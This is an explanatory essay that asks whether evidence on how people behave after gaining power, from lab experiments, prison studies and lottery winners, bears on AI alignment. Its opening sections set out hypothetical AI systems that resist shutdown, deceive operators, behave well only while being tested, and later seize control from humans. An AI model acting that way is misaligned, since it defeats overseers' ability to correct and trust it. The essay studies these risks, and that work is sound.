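# Do Human Values Survive Sudden Power? What the Record Suggests About Trained AI Systems

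## Why would human conduct under power tell us anything about AI?

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems whose aims match what their makers intended. Some alignment researchers expect a system that behaves well today to stop doing so once it becomes much more capable. To make this plausible, they often cite human examples, such as the honest official who takes office and starts to enrich himself, or the rebel who wins and then governs like the man he overthrew.

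The argument depends on a claim about how people behave when they gain power, which historians and psychologists can check, and on the claim that AI systems resemble people in the relevant ways, which is much harder to check.

### The thesis and its terms

The makers of a modern AI system do not write out the rules it follows. They begin with an artificial neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. They give the network a task, score the result, and adjust the numbers so that better-scoring behaviour becomes likelier. Then they do it again, a great many times. This is training. The writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, stresses that it leaves the makers with a system that works and with little idea of how or why it works. They have to infer its aims mostly from its behaviour. (An "aim" here is a state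 of the world that a system's calculations work towards, as a chess program aims at checkmate. The word implies nothing about feelings.)

One example can illustrate four more terms that come up often. Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, an online wiki entry, mentions a cleaning robot that learns its job in a factory and then goes to work in an office. The robot's **capability** is what it can do, such as find its way around, pick things up and scrub, whatever its aims. Its **alignment** is how closely its aims and conduct match what its makers intended, which was to clean the floors without ruining anything. The move to the office is a **distribution shift**, a change from the kind of situations that shaped the robot's behaviour to a different kind. **Generalization** is how behaviour learned in training carries over to situations that training didn't cover.

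Suppose the robot gets around the office well but shreds every document it finds on the floor, because in the factory anything on the floor was rubbish. Its capability generalized to the office, but its alignment did not. A robot that bumped into the desks would be a nuisance but less worrying, because it could do little with whatever aims it had.

The thesis is that the shredding robot is typical, and that as an AI system grows more capable, its abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good aims will.

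Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment, gave the thesis its best-known form in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that at some point a system's abilities will reach far beyond its training, into fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment will not carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He illustrates it with an imaginary company that trains its systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue objectives stated in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, to refrain from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the systems still think accurately, but they begin to resist shutdown and to deceive their operators where deception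 is useful.

Soares argues that a system's skill at reasoning would survive but the goals its makers prefer would not. In his account, very different training tasks all push a system towards the same ways of reasoning well, because those ways rest on a simple common structure, much as every problem about bags of apples rests on the same arithmetic. Nothing comparable pushes it towards its makers' goals. Worse, staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to override its trained habit of accepting shutdown.

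Soares says he is summarizing his position more than arguing for it, and the position is hard to test in advance. Language models can answer moral questions about as well as they answer other questions, but this does not reassure him, since he expects systems to look good on such measures before the turn. He concedes that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might systems that passed certain levels of ability without a turn, though he does not say which levels. Other writers hold the opposite view. Beren Millidge, for example, argues that alignment is likely to generalize further than capability. Steven Byrnes reviews the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and notes that a more capable agent creates much of its own distribution shift by inventing new options.

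### Two analogies with humans

Soares's central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced creatures that enjoyed food and sex. Humans eventually became clever enough to understand what selection had favoured, but they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without conceiving. In this analogy, natural selection stands for training and the human species stands for the trained system. The gap is between what selection favoured and what humans came to want.

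The other analogy concerns a single person. Parents, neighbours and courts correspond to training, and the person corresponds to the AI system. The person gains power without becoming any cleverer, and the gap is between their conduct before and after.

The argument from human conduct under power is logically independent of the evolutionary analogy, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve humans misbehaving. If everyone who ever gained power had governed well, people would still use contraception, and the evolutionary analogy would be just as strong. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, lists the two under separate headings and says that a reader can believe any one of the arguments on his list without believing the others. He uses evolution to illustrate how hard it is to make an agent that actually tries to do what its makers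 want. He discusses power under the "human safety problem", the claim that no human is safe in the sense that giving that person absolute power would lead to a good long-term future.

Ngo's human safety problem was originally a worry about humans. If even a kind person cannot safely hold absolute power, an AI system that faithfully carried out that person's values might not be safe either. Using human conduct under power as evidence about how a trained system's own aims will hold up also requires assuming that the system resembles the person.

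The two analogies also rest on different kinds of evidence. Evolution has produced one species with human-level intelligence, which Soares calls the one real example available. Many thousands of people have gained power, and some of them behaved well. The personal analogy is therefore much easier to test, but it may fit AI less closely, because gaining power may not be the same kind of change as gaining capability. The record of rulers, heirs and soldiers bears only on the personal analogy.

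It is also the analogy with a long history. The sentence everyone quotes comes from a letter of 5 April 1887 in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, from the Catholic historian Lord Acton to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman who was writing a history of the papacy: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." People who shorten this to "power corrupts" drop the words "tends to", and with them the room for exceptions. (Acton put no such hedge on absolute power.)

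Acton and Creighton were arguing about how historians should judge the dead. Acton had reviewed Creighton's volumes and rejected the picture of the later medieval popes as tolerant and enlightened, because popes from Innocent III onwards had built a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and laws. He also rejected the idea that historians should judge popes and kings with a presumption in their favour. He wrote that any presumption should be against the powerful and should grow with their power, since historians must make up for the courts that never tried them. Creighton replied four days later and conceded a good deal. He agreed that men in power almost always have lower morals than the mass of people. But he thought that a man who does wrong for the sake of an institution differs from one who does wrong for himself, and that there is usually a limit to how badly the powerful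 can behave without being punished.

So Acton's sentence is a rule about blame, backed by a few notorious examples. He did not estimate how often power corrupts or really explain how it does. In the same passage, he calls great men almost always bad, even when they have influence but no authority, which suggests that some of their badness comes before they hold office.

### The King Lear problem

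Karnofsky turned the personal analogy into a problem about testing AI systems and named it after King Lear. In Shakespeare's play, Lear gives up the throne and divides his kingdom according to how warmly his daughters declare their love for him. The two who flatter him get the land, and once they have power and he has none, they show their contempt for him.

Karnofsky compares two periods in an AI system's life. During development, people decide which systems to modify, shut down or release. Later, large numbers of systems may be working throughout the economy with a lot of autonomy, and they may have the chance to take control from people permanently. He calls this change arguably the most inconvenient distribution shift possible. A system with the wrong aims has a reason to behave well during development, because good behaviour gets it released. If it can tell the two periods apart, its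 good behaviour under human control may be very weak evidence of what it will do once it is in control.

Karnofsky compares the problem to the Volkswagen scandal. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on real roads and by working out what the software did. Neither method is straightforward for AI. A road test would mean giving an AI system a real opportunity to disempower humanity. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes much the same difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes". The system has to reject the catastrophic option the first time, and nobody can safely offer it that option as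 an experiment. Karnofsky suggests some partial remedies. Developers could simulate such opportunities and penalize a system for taking them, or learn to read a network's inner workings well enough to detect deception.

Lear's daughters were lying, but good conduct can also fail without any deceit. MIRI's *Truth and Advantage*, which Soares wrote in reply to a draft of Karnofsky's essay, gives the example of Paul Tibbets, the pilot who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. His mother probably taught him not to hurt people. Soares imagines observers who watch the boy nurse an injured sparrow and conclude that he would never commit a murder. They could have been right about his feelings, but the aversion he had learned was not triggered when the killing was part of a bombing mission. This is weak evidence, because it concerns one man acting under orders in a war, and people still disagree about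 whether he did wrong. But it does show that even with a perfect lie detector, a developer could establish that a system is sincere and still not know what it will do in a new situation.

### The argument, step by step

With the terms in place, the argument from human conduct looks like this:

1. People mostly behave well while other people can constrain them.
2. Many of them behave worse after they gain power or enter circumstances unlike those in which they learned to behave.
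3. A trained AI system is like a person in the respects that cause the change.
4. So a trained system's good behaviour may fail as its capability grows.

Premise 1 gains support wherever people follow the rules while others can see and punish them. It would lose support if people misbehaved just as much under observation, since power would then have little good behaviour to undo. The premise leaves open why people behave well. Karnofsky borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials. Some applicants want to help, some will say whatever pleases the child, and some are after the money, but all of them may interview well. To tell them apart, the child would want to know what each does when sure that nobody will find out.

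Most of the human evidence concerns premise 2. The best studies would follow the same people before and after they gained power and compare them with similar people who gained none, with chance deciding who got it. A long list of wicked kings is much weaker evidence, because the kings may have been ruthless before they reached the throne, and an ordinary bad temper does far more damage in a king than in a shopkeeper. Evidence against the premise would come from people who gained power unexpectedly and carried on as before, or who handed back power they could have kept. The proportion of people who change also matters, because "many" can be true even if most do not. The premise covers unfamiliar circumstances as well as power, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

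Premise 3 depends on why good conduct breaks down under power. A forum comment that Issawiki reproduces supports the premise by arguing that human friendliness is largely a tool for cooperating with people of similar power and often breaks down when someone acquires a lot more, so a system that faithfully imitates human friendliness will copy the breakdown. If that is the cause, or if good habits fail simply because people learned them in a narrow range of situations, a trained system may well share the weakness. It may not if the cause lies in human biology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, has traced corruption by power to what natural selection favoured in human ancestors.

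A system without the human weakness could still have others of its own. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* considers systems with quite alien motives. He points out that image classifiers can be reliable enough for real use despite making mistakes no human would make, and he thinks alien motives might also be good enough. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to make a smarter-than-human system turn down power over humans.

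The conclusion uses "may", which is about as strong a claim as an analogy can support. Soares claims that alignment will predictably fail, but a human record with a fair number of exceptions would not support a claim that strong. Direct evidence would come from observing whether trained systems behave worse in unfamiliar situations as their abilities grow.

A further complication is that conduct can stay good after aims have gone bad. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) imagines a superintelligent machine that gives human welfare no weight. The machine can either buy zinc from humans or steal it. It does best if it steals and goes unpunished, less well if it buys, and worst if it steals and humans punish it. Humans will punish a theft if they lose less by punishing it than by letting it pass. The machine can predict this, so it buys. If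 humans would lose more by punishing, it steals.

Thompson then removes the punishment and finds that the machine may still hold back. Humans might be able to flee to a rival machine or refuse to produce more than they need to subsist unless it pays in advance, or the machine might be patient enough to want them productive next year. In his model, the worst outcome requires a short-sighted machine, no credible sanctions and no exit, all at once. But the machine is misaligned from the beginning, so anyone who watched it buy zinc would see good behaviour and learn mainly that the incentives were working.

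## Does power change behaviour in controlled experiments?

Experimenters can give power to some people at random and withhold it from others, which almost never happens in history. This removes the worry that the powerful were already ruthless before they gained power, as some kings may have been. If the groups then behave differently on average, the cause is the power or something else the experimenter gave them with it.

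### How experimenters create power

The oldest method is to assign roles, making one student a supervisor or guard and another a worker or prisoner. The authority is real, if slight, but a student made supervisor may simply do what he thinks supervisors do.

Other experimenters let one participant decide how much money the others will earn, which makes the harm real and easy to measure. But someone who controls more money usually also has more to gain by taking it, so it is difficult to separate the effect of power from the effect of temptation.

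The easiest method is recall, in which participants spend a few minutes writing about a time when they had power over someone, while a comparison group writes about a time when someone had power over them. It is also the most common method, at least in research on helping. Of the 106 effects that Zhu, He and Sun (2024) collected in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, 66 came from recall and similar exercises, 29 from roles or control over resources, and most of the rest from subtler cues.

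Asking participants to recall having power can isolate the feeling of power, because nothing else about their circumstances changes. But they have no actual power when they make their choices, and they may guess what the experimenter hopes to see. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) makes both criticisms and adds that the stakes in such studies are usually low or imaginary. A field experiment described on an LSE blog did test the feeling of power in real workplaces. Over ten workdays, 108 managers received a treatment meant to induce that feeling on half the days, so that each manager's ordinary days could serve as the comparison.

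### Supervisors and their workers

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers in a simulated job. He told half of them that they had powers such as raising or cutting their workers' pay and transferring them. The other half could only use persuasion. The workers did not exist, and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance, so any difference in how the two groups judged the workers came from the supervisors.

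The students with powers used them. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013), an undergraduate thesis, reports that they relied on persuasion in only 32 (16%) of their 198 attempts to influence their workers. The other supervisors always used persuasion, but they had no other means, so this contrast proves little.

Supervisors who could offer raises and threaten deductions rated their workers lower than supervisors without those powers did, and they tended to attribute the workers' effort to outside causes such as pay. Supervisors without the powers were almost three times as likely to credit the workers' own motivation. Only 35% of supervisors with the powers wanted to meet a worker over coffee or a coke, compared with 79% of those without. Among supervisors with the powers, those who had tried to influence the workers more often thought less of them. One explanation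 is that someone who keeps offering raises and threatening deductions comes to believe that these are why the workers make an effort.

Still, with fourteen students in each group, the coffee result amounts to about five people in one group against eleven in the other. MacLellan searched for a published replication and asked specialists in the field, but found none in about four decades. His own pilot did not reproduce the pattern, though it was too small to overturn Kipnis's result. Across 28 attempts at leadership, his participants hardly ever used formal powers, whether or not he had given them any, and those with and without powers showed no obvious difference in their opinions of their workers.

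### Seeing things from the other side

Adam Galinsky and colleagues, in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), tested whether power makes people worse at imagining another person's point of view. They ran four experiments and a correlational study. In the best-known experiment, participants recalled having power or lacking it, and then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. They could draw it to read correctly to someone facing them, or to read correctly from their own point of view, which made it backwards to everyone else. About a third of the high-power group drew it from their own point of view, compared with about one in eight of the low-power group. In two further experiments, high-power participants were less likely to take into account that other people lacked information they had themselves.

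Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated the forehead experiment in *Many Labs 3* (2016), with students from twenty participant pools and an additional online sample, and found practically no difference between the groups. There is also contrary evidence on attention. MacLellan describes an experiment by Overbeck and Park (2001) in which participants played professors or students and exchanged emails about a meeting. The "professors" later remembered more of the exchange than the "students", perhaps because they felt responsible for it.

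Even solid evidence that power makes people forget how things look to a subordinate would not by itself show that power corrupts them, because they may do harm by accident without taking anything for themselves.

### Leaders who divide real money

In their first experiment, Bendahan and colleagues recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school, made 162 of them leaders at random, and let each leader decide once how much they and their followers would earn. The followers sat in the same room but had no say, and everyone stayed anonymous.

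A leader with one follower could keep the default split of 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower, or give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20. With the harmful option, the leader gained 50 points and the follower lost 60. Some leaders also had a very harmful option, with which they gained 150 points and their followers lost 180. In both harmful options the leader gained five points for every six that the followers lost, so the group's total fell.

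The experimenters varied the number of followers and whether the very harmful option was available. In their statistical model, the chance that a leader chose one of the harmful options was:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Among these students, the strongest leaders were twice as likely as the weakest to enrich themselves in a way that cost someone else more than they gained. Even among the weakest, about four in ten did so.

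Bendahan and colleagues explain the increase with a short formula. Let *x* be how much the leader takes, *n* the most that the group's norms allow, and *l* the leader's gain from each unit taken. The leader's satisfaction is then

*U = L + l·x − c(p) · max(x − n, 0)*

where *L* is the leader's starting pay and *c(p)* is the psychological cost of each unit taken beyond the norm, for a leader with power *p*. Up to *n*, taking more brings no discomfort. Beyond *n*, the leader goes on taking only if *l* is larger than *c(p)*. The key assumption is that *c* falls as *p* rises, so power dulls the discomfort of breaking a norm.

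The results fit this assumption, but they also fit explanations in which nobody's conscience changes. Bendahan and colleagues concede that leaders with three followers spread the damage. Each follower loses 20 points instead of 60 under the ordinary harmful option, and a leader may see that as a smaller wrong. The extra option is also more tempting. If breaking a norm causes the same guilt however much a leader takes, a leader could turn down 50 points and accept 150 without any change in conscience.

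### Breaking one's own rule

The second experiment comes closer to testing whether people abandon their earlier standards. Before anyone knew who would lead, the experimenters asked 270 students which option a responsible leader should choose. Only 3.33% named the harmful one. The experimenters announced the result to everyone, appointed leaders at random, and had them play fifteen rounds in three stages of five. The final sample included 168 leaders, who all began with one follower. Of these, 72 received two more followers in the second stage and the very harmful option in the third.

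Among the leaders who had rejected the harmful option in the poll, 47% of those with low power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with only 19% of those with high power. The model's estimated chance that a high-power leader would choose a harmful option in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. For low-power leaders it stayed between 13% and 15%.

This experiment is the best laboratory evidence that gaining power changes conduct. It tracked the same people before and after they gained power, the money was real (leaders took home $59.21 on average), and the leaders broke a rule they had endorsed. However, more than half of the low-power leaders broke it too. The opportunity to take money without any sanction accounted for much of the misconduct, and extra power increased it.

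The timing also gives some support to the temptation explanation. The clear increase came when the experimenters added the lucrative option, while adding followers produced a smaller one, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This evidence isn't conclusive, because in the first experiment extra followers alone raised the figure from 39% to 61%.

The leaders may still have believed in the rule while they broke it, or their belief may have changed too. Bendahan and colleagues did not ask them again afterwards. Rustichini and Villeval (2012), whose abstract appears in *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, had people state their principles of fairness for three games about dividing money. A week later, the same people played the games for real and then stated their principles again. Their principles had shifted to fit the roles they had played and the choices they had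 made. This self-justification is a change in stated values, though it seems to follow conduct as much as cause it.

### Approach and inhibition

In 2003, the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published the dominant theory in this field. It starts from the facts that powerful people can get more of what they want and that other people are less able to interfere with them or punish them.

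The theory then distinguishes two broad tendencies in human motivation, approach (going after rewards) and inhibition (watching for threats and holding back). Having plenty of rewards and few threats strengthens approach, while depending on other people's goodwill strengthens inhibition. So people with power should notice rewards more than threats, think quickly and automatically instead of deliberately, feel better, and act with less restraint.

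The theory explains why power would make people less restrained, but not why it would make them greedy or cruel. A person with less restraint does more of what he was already inclined to do, whether that is speaking up for a colleague or taking the colleague's bonus. Predicting harm therefore requires some further fact about the person or the situation.

The largest test of the theory so far supports it overall. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, pooled 1,712 effects from 813 independent samples with 269,534 participants. It found that power was more strongly linked to approach than to inhibition, and that power influenced behaviour through attention, thought and feeling, but mainly through feeling. This is good evidence for the theory but only indirect evidence on whether power corrupts, since much unrestrained behaviour harms nobody.

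### Who behaves worse?

If power loosens restraint, its effect should depend on what the person was restraining. Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) selected students who keep track of what they give and get in relationships (an exchange orientation) and students who attend to what others need (a communal orientation). The students divided a set of tasks between themselves and absent participants. According to MacLellan's summary, exchange-oriented students used their position to leave more of the work to others, while communal students took on more of it themselves.

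Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found something similar for moral identity, which is how central being moral is to a person's sense of self. According to Bendahan and colleagues' summary of the study, people with a weak moral identity were more prone to self-interested behaviour when given power.

In two experiments by the psychologist Grigorios Lamprinakos and his colleagues, the effect of power depended on what participants had just been thinking about, not on their character. Lamprinakos describes the studies in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). Participants first listed either favourable or unfavourable thoughts about cheating, then recalled having high or low power. In the first study, students reported how likely they were to be unfaithful to a partner. In the second, online workers could exaggerate their scores on a set of problems to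 win up to $4. In both studies, power increased cheating among people who had listed favourable thoughts and reduced it among those who had listed unfavourable ones. Lamprinakos's explanation is that power makes people trust whatever is already on their minds.

This result depends on recalled power and compares high power only with low. It is also hard to reconcile with the Swiss experiment. The leaders there had just said what a responsible leader should do, and the experimenters had just told them that nearly everyone agreed. On Lamprinakos's account, extra power should have made them follow that rule, but most of them broke it. One possible reason is that an opinion about what leaders should do is a weaker thought than a list of one's own reasons against cheating. Another is that the Swiss leaders made fifteen decisions for larger sums, and over that many decisions the money came to matter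 more to them than the rule.

Leaders who had scored high on honesty in a personality questionnaire several weeks earlier made fewer harmful choices at the start, but more power worsened their conduct about as much as anyone else's. This makes it harder to argue that power corrupts only bad people. It doesn't refute DeCelles and colleagues, who measured a different trait, but it suggests that a person's good conduct under weak temptation is a poor guide to how much that conduct will worsen with more power.

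The experimenters measured leaders' testosterone in saliva before the game. Power's effect on the growth of harmful choices was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. Mead (2018) proposes that narcissism links power to corruption, and favours the explanation that power increases a person's sense of entitlement, especially in people with high testosterone.

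### What the averages look like

Averages over many studies are hard to interpret because different teams count different behaviour. Zhang and Wei (2023), who come closest to answering the question, pooled 132 samples and found that people with more power (control over what others get) behave more unethically, while people with more status (respect from others) behave less unethically. Power and status often occur together, but a respected person has a reputation to lose. *Power corrupts, but control doesn’t* similarly distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life, and attributes the antisocial effects only to power over others.

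*The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) reports that power was associated with somewhat more approach behaviour, both harmful and useful. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, power correlated at 0.19 with harmful kinds, such as dishonesty, aggression and abusive supervision, and at 0.21 with useful kinds, such as innovation and speaking up. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation between people, and the correlation with harmful behaviour varied so widely from study to study that in some settings the true relationship is probably zero or negative.

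Wei and Jiao also separated the position people hold from how powerful they feel. Felt power correlated with approach behaviour at 0.23, but actual position at only 0.09. Many managers apparently don't feel very powerful. Part of the gap may also come from the method, since people who rate both their power and their behaviour generously on the same questionnaire can create a correlation between the two. These correlations don't establish that the power came first.

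Zhu and colleagues examined whether power makes people less helpful. On average, power had no clear effect on helping in either direction, whether it was created by roles or by recall, and in both published and unpublished studies. But the effect depended on whether other people could see the helpful act. Zhu and colleagues measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups in standard deviations (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). High power increased helping by 0.75 when others could see it and reduced it by 0.37 when nobody could, though the interval for the reduction (−0.76 to 0.02) just includes zero. Power also increased helping by 0.72 when the request appealed to the helper's own interests.

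If this is right, a powerful person's public generosity is a poor guide to what he does in private. But the numbers come from very few experiments. The average for visible behaviour uses ten effects from a handful of research teams, and four of them look like two experiments entered twice, once from a thesis and once from an article with the same sample sizes. Those four include the three largest effects. The other six are all positive, between 0.45 and 1.04, so the direction of the effect seems more certain than its size.

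The evidence on unseen behaviour is weaker. For five of its thirteen effects, the data table gives a negative result but an interval that is mostly or entirely positive, so one of the two must be wrong. If the intervals are only missing their minus signs, the simple average of the thirteen effects stays at about −0.4. If the effects themselves have the wrong sign, the average rises to slightly above zero, and the finding that power makes people meaner in private disappears. One experiment by Yao Qi and colleagues doesn't have this error and still shows the contrast. Power raised donations that others could see by about half a standard deviation and lowered donations they couldn't see by slightly more. The experiment had 36 people in each group, and the donations were self-reported.

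### High power or low power?

Another problem throughout this literature is that comparing a high-power group with a low-power group can show that the groups differ, but not which group changed. Suppose the people who recalled being powerless became unusually careful and polite, while the people who recalled having power behaved as usual. The results would look the same as if power had made people inconsiderate.

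Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, examined 399 studies and found that 257 of them (64.4%) compared high-power and low-power groups without a neutral group. Of those that offered an interpretation, more than half attributed the difference to high power anyway, and only 6.2% to low power. Only 68 of the 399 studies compared both groups with a neutral one.

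In their own experiments, Schaerer and colleagues found that people with low power took less action, whereas people with high power take more. But both groups treated other people as means to an end, and to the same extent. They argue that any unequal relationship makes both sides more calculating. On this view, some of the damage usually blamed on power comes from inequality and affects the person at the bottom too.

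The criticism applies to the forehead experiment, which had no neutral group, but much less to the Swiss one. In the Swiss experiment, even the weakest leader had complete control over someone's pay, and the leaders who gained power chose differently than they had before.

### The prison studies

Most people still think of Philip Zimbardo's 1971 Stanford prison experiment as the evidence that power corrupts. He randomly assigned healthy students to be guards or prisoners in a university basement. The guards forced prisoners to do push-ups, denied them the toilet and made them sleep on concrete. Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six of the planned 14 days. In the usual account, ordinary young men became absorbed in their roles.

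Thibault Le Texier searched the experiment's archives and interviewed fifteen participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the guards had received precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners, and that nobody had told them they were subjects too. He also reports that participants were hardly ever fully absorbed in the situation. If so, the guards were partly doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, and the study would be closer to Stanley Milgram's work on obedience than to a test of how people use their own power.

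In 2001 the psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a prison study with the BBC and did not tell the guards how to behave. The guards were uncomfortable with authority and never agreed on how to use it. The prisoners united and brought the regime down, and guards and prisoners then set up a commune together. When the commune began to fail, some participants planned a harsher regime than the first, and the researchers ended the study early. Giving people a powerful role was not enough to make them tyrants. But the guards knew they would appear on national television, which gave them a good reason to behave well if Zhu and colleagues are right about visible conduct.

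### The size of laboratory power

The Swiss leaders had about as much real power as anyone in these experiments. At most, they could choose among four ways to divide money with three anonymous students. The most successful leader earned $98.06. Leaders could not reward friends, silence critics, change the rules or stay on after the last round, and their followers could not flatter them, resist them or leave.

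The laboratory setting could bias the results in either direction. A ruler can gain a fortune by abusing power and may lose his freedom or his life by giving it up, so experiments with small prizes could well understate the effect. But the laboratory also removes much of what restrains a ruler, which could overstate it. Bendahan and colleagues point out that most leaders consider the risk of getting caught before they do something antisocial, and their game had no such risk. The money their leaders took also came from a research budget, and the followers had not worked for it and did not depend on it.

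The most important difference is probably time. The first Swiss experiment took about fifteen minutes, and everyone knew the power would end when the session did. The leaders had no time to get used to power, to surround themselves with people who agreed with them, or to acquire victims and enemies who would make it dangerous to give up power.

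## Do people's values change after a lottery win or an inheritance?

No leader in the Swiss experiment took home as much as $100. A lottery winner can receive ten thousand times as much and keep it for decades. A windfall that large differs from power, but it removes some of the pressures that may make people behave well, such as having to please an employer or a relative who might lend them money. If good conduct depends mainly on those pressures, some winners should start to behave worse.

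### Lotteries as experiments

Comparing rich and poor people can't show how money affects people, because the two groups also differ in education, upbringing and much else. Lottery players also differ from each other, and some buy far more tickets than others. But among players with the same number of tickets in the same draw, winning and the size of the prize depend only on luck.

Sweden keeps unusually complete records, which the economists Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues used in *Pocketbook Politics* (2024) to study more than 400,000 people who won about a billion dollars in total. Some had bought a scratch card called Triss, which sent lucky buyers to a television show to scratch a second ticket. That ticket paid either $7,000 to $700,000 at once or a monthly sum for up to 50 years. Others subscribed to Kombi, a lottery run by a company that the Social Democratic Party owns. The rest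 had savings accounts that entered them in prize draws.

The economists sort players with equal chances into groups and then estimate

*y = αL + Xβ + Zγ + ε*

Here *y* is some fact about a player after the draw, such as his income or his answer to a survey question. *L* is the prize in units of $100,000, *X* records which group the player belongs to, *Z* covers background facts such as age, and *ε* is everything else. The quantity of interest is *α*, the effect of an extra $100,000. Because the equation includes *X*, the estimate of *α* comes only from comparing players who had the same chances in the draw.

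The players seem fairly ordinary. About half of all Swedes have one of the savings accounts, according to Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Poor People Commit More Crime?* (2023). Brännlund and colleagues found that players had slightly higher incomes and fewer degrees than other Swedes of the same age and sex.

### Work, inheritance and ruin

In the classic American study, *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* (2001), Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote surveyed people who had played the Megabucks lottery in Massachusetts in the mid-1980s. The major prizes ran from $22,000 to nearly $9.7 million. For each extra dollar of prize money, winners earned about 11 cents less from work, and the drop was larger among people between 55 and 65. Excluding the very largest prizes, winners saved about 16% of the money and put small amounts into cars and houses, according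 to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre specializing in randomized studies.

The Swedish figures are close to these. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues found in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017) that winners' earnings fell at once and stayed lower. Their model implies that someone who wins at 20 gives up 17 cents of lifetime earnings per dollar won, and someone who wins at 60 gives up 4 cents.

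Winners work a little less, but most of them keep working. Even those who quit may not have changed their values. Someone who always disliked his job and can now afford to leave it still wants the same things as before.

Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, argued that a parent who leaves a son enormous wealth generally deadens the son's talents and energies. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen (1993) tested this "Carnegie conjecture" on American tax records from before and after people inherited. A single person who inherited about $150,000 was roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as one who inherited less than $25,000. That is a much larger effect than the lottery studies found, but inheritances are not random. People who expect a large one may plan their careers around it, and heirs have usually just lost a parent, which can change how a person wants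 to live. In any case, Carnegie was worried about idleness, which is quite different from corruption.

The National Endowment for Financial Education, an American non-profit, said in 2018 that it had no research to back a figure newspapers often credit to it, that 70% of lottery winners go bankrupt within a few years. Scott Hankins, Mark Hoekstra and Paige Marta Skiba (2011) compared bankruptcy filings by Florida winners of $50,000 to $150,000 with filings by winners of less than $10,000. In the first two years after winning, the bigger winners were half as likely to file. Over the next three years they were more likely to file, by enough to cancel the earlier difference.

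Over five years, the larger prizes neither ruined people nor rescued them. Among those who went bankrupt after a large win, the median winner could have paid off all his unsecured debts with the prize but had not. The money seems not to have changed their financial habits. Brännlund and colleagues point out that Swedish winners spend their prizes over several decades and keep a good share in safe investments.

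The same team mentions that married winners keep most of the prize for themselves and cut back on work more than their spouses do, and infers that winners feel entitled to the money. Mead also uses entitlement to explain corruption, but feeling entitled to one's own prize is much milder than feeling entitled to what belongs to someone else.

### Are winners any happier?

In a 1978 paper, Philip Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery with 22 people who had not won. The winners were not significantly happier, and they took less pleasure in everyday things such as chatting with a friend. With 22 people in each group, only a very large difference would have stood out from chance, but many writers have concluded from the study that people soon get used to anything.

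For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed thousands of people between 5 and 22 years after a lottery draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, mostly because they were more satisfied with their finances, and this effect showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

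According to the approach-inhibition theory, power changes behaviour mainly by changing how people feel. If a windfall improves people's opinion of their lives much more than their mood, it may barely trigger that mechanism. A winner's unchanged behaviour would then be weak evidence about how he would behave with power.

### Crime

Conviction records show conduct directly, without relying on people to report their own behavior honestly. To test whether poverty causes crime, Cesarini, Isen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*, matched Swedish lottery players to every criminal conviction in the country from 1975 to 2017, and American winners to prison records from 2011 to 2022. Men in the bottom tenth of incomes are 60 times as likely as men in the top tenth to receive a prison sentence within five years in the United States, and 20 times as likely in Sweden.

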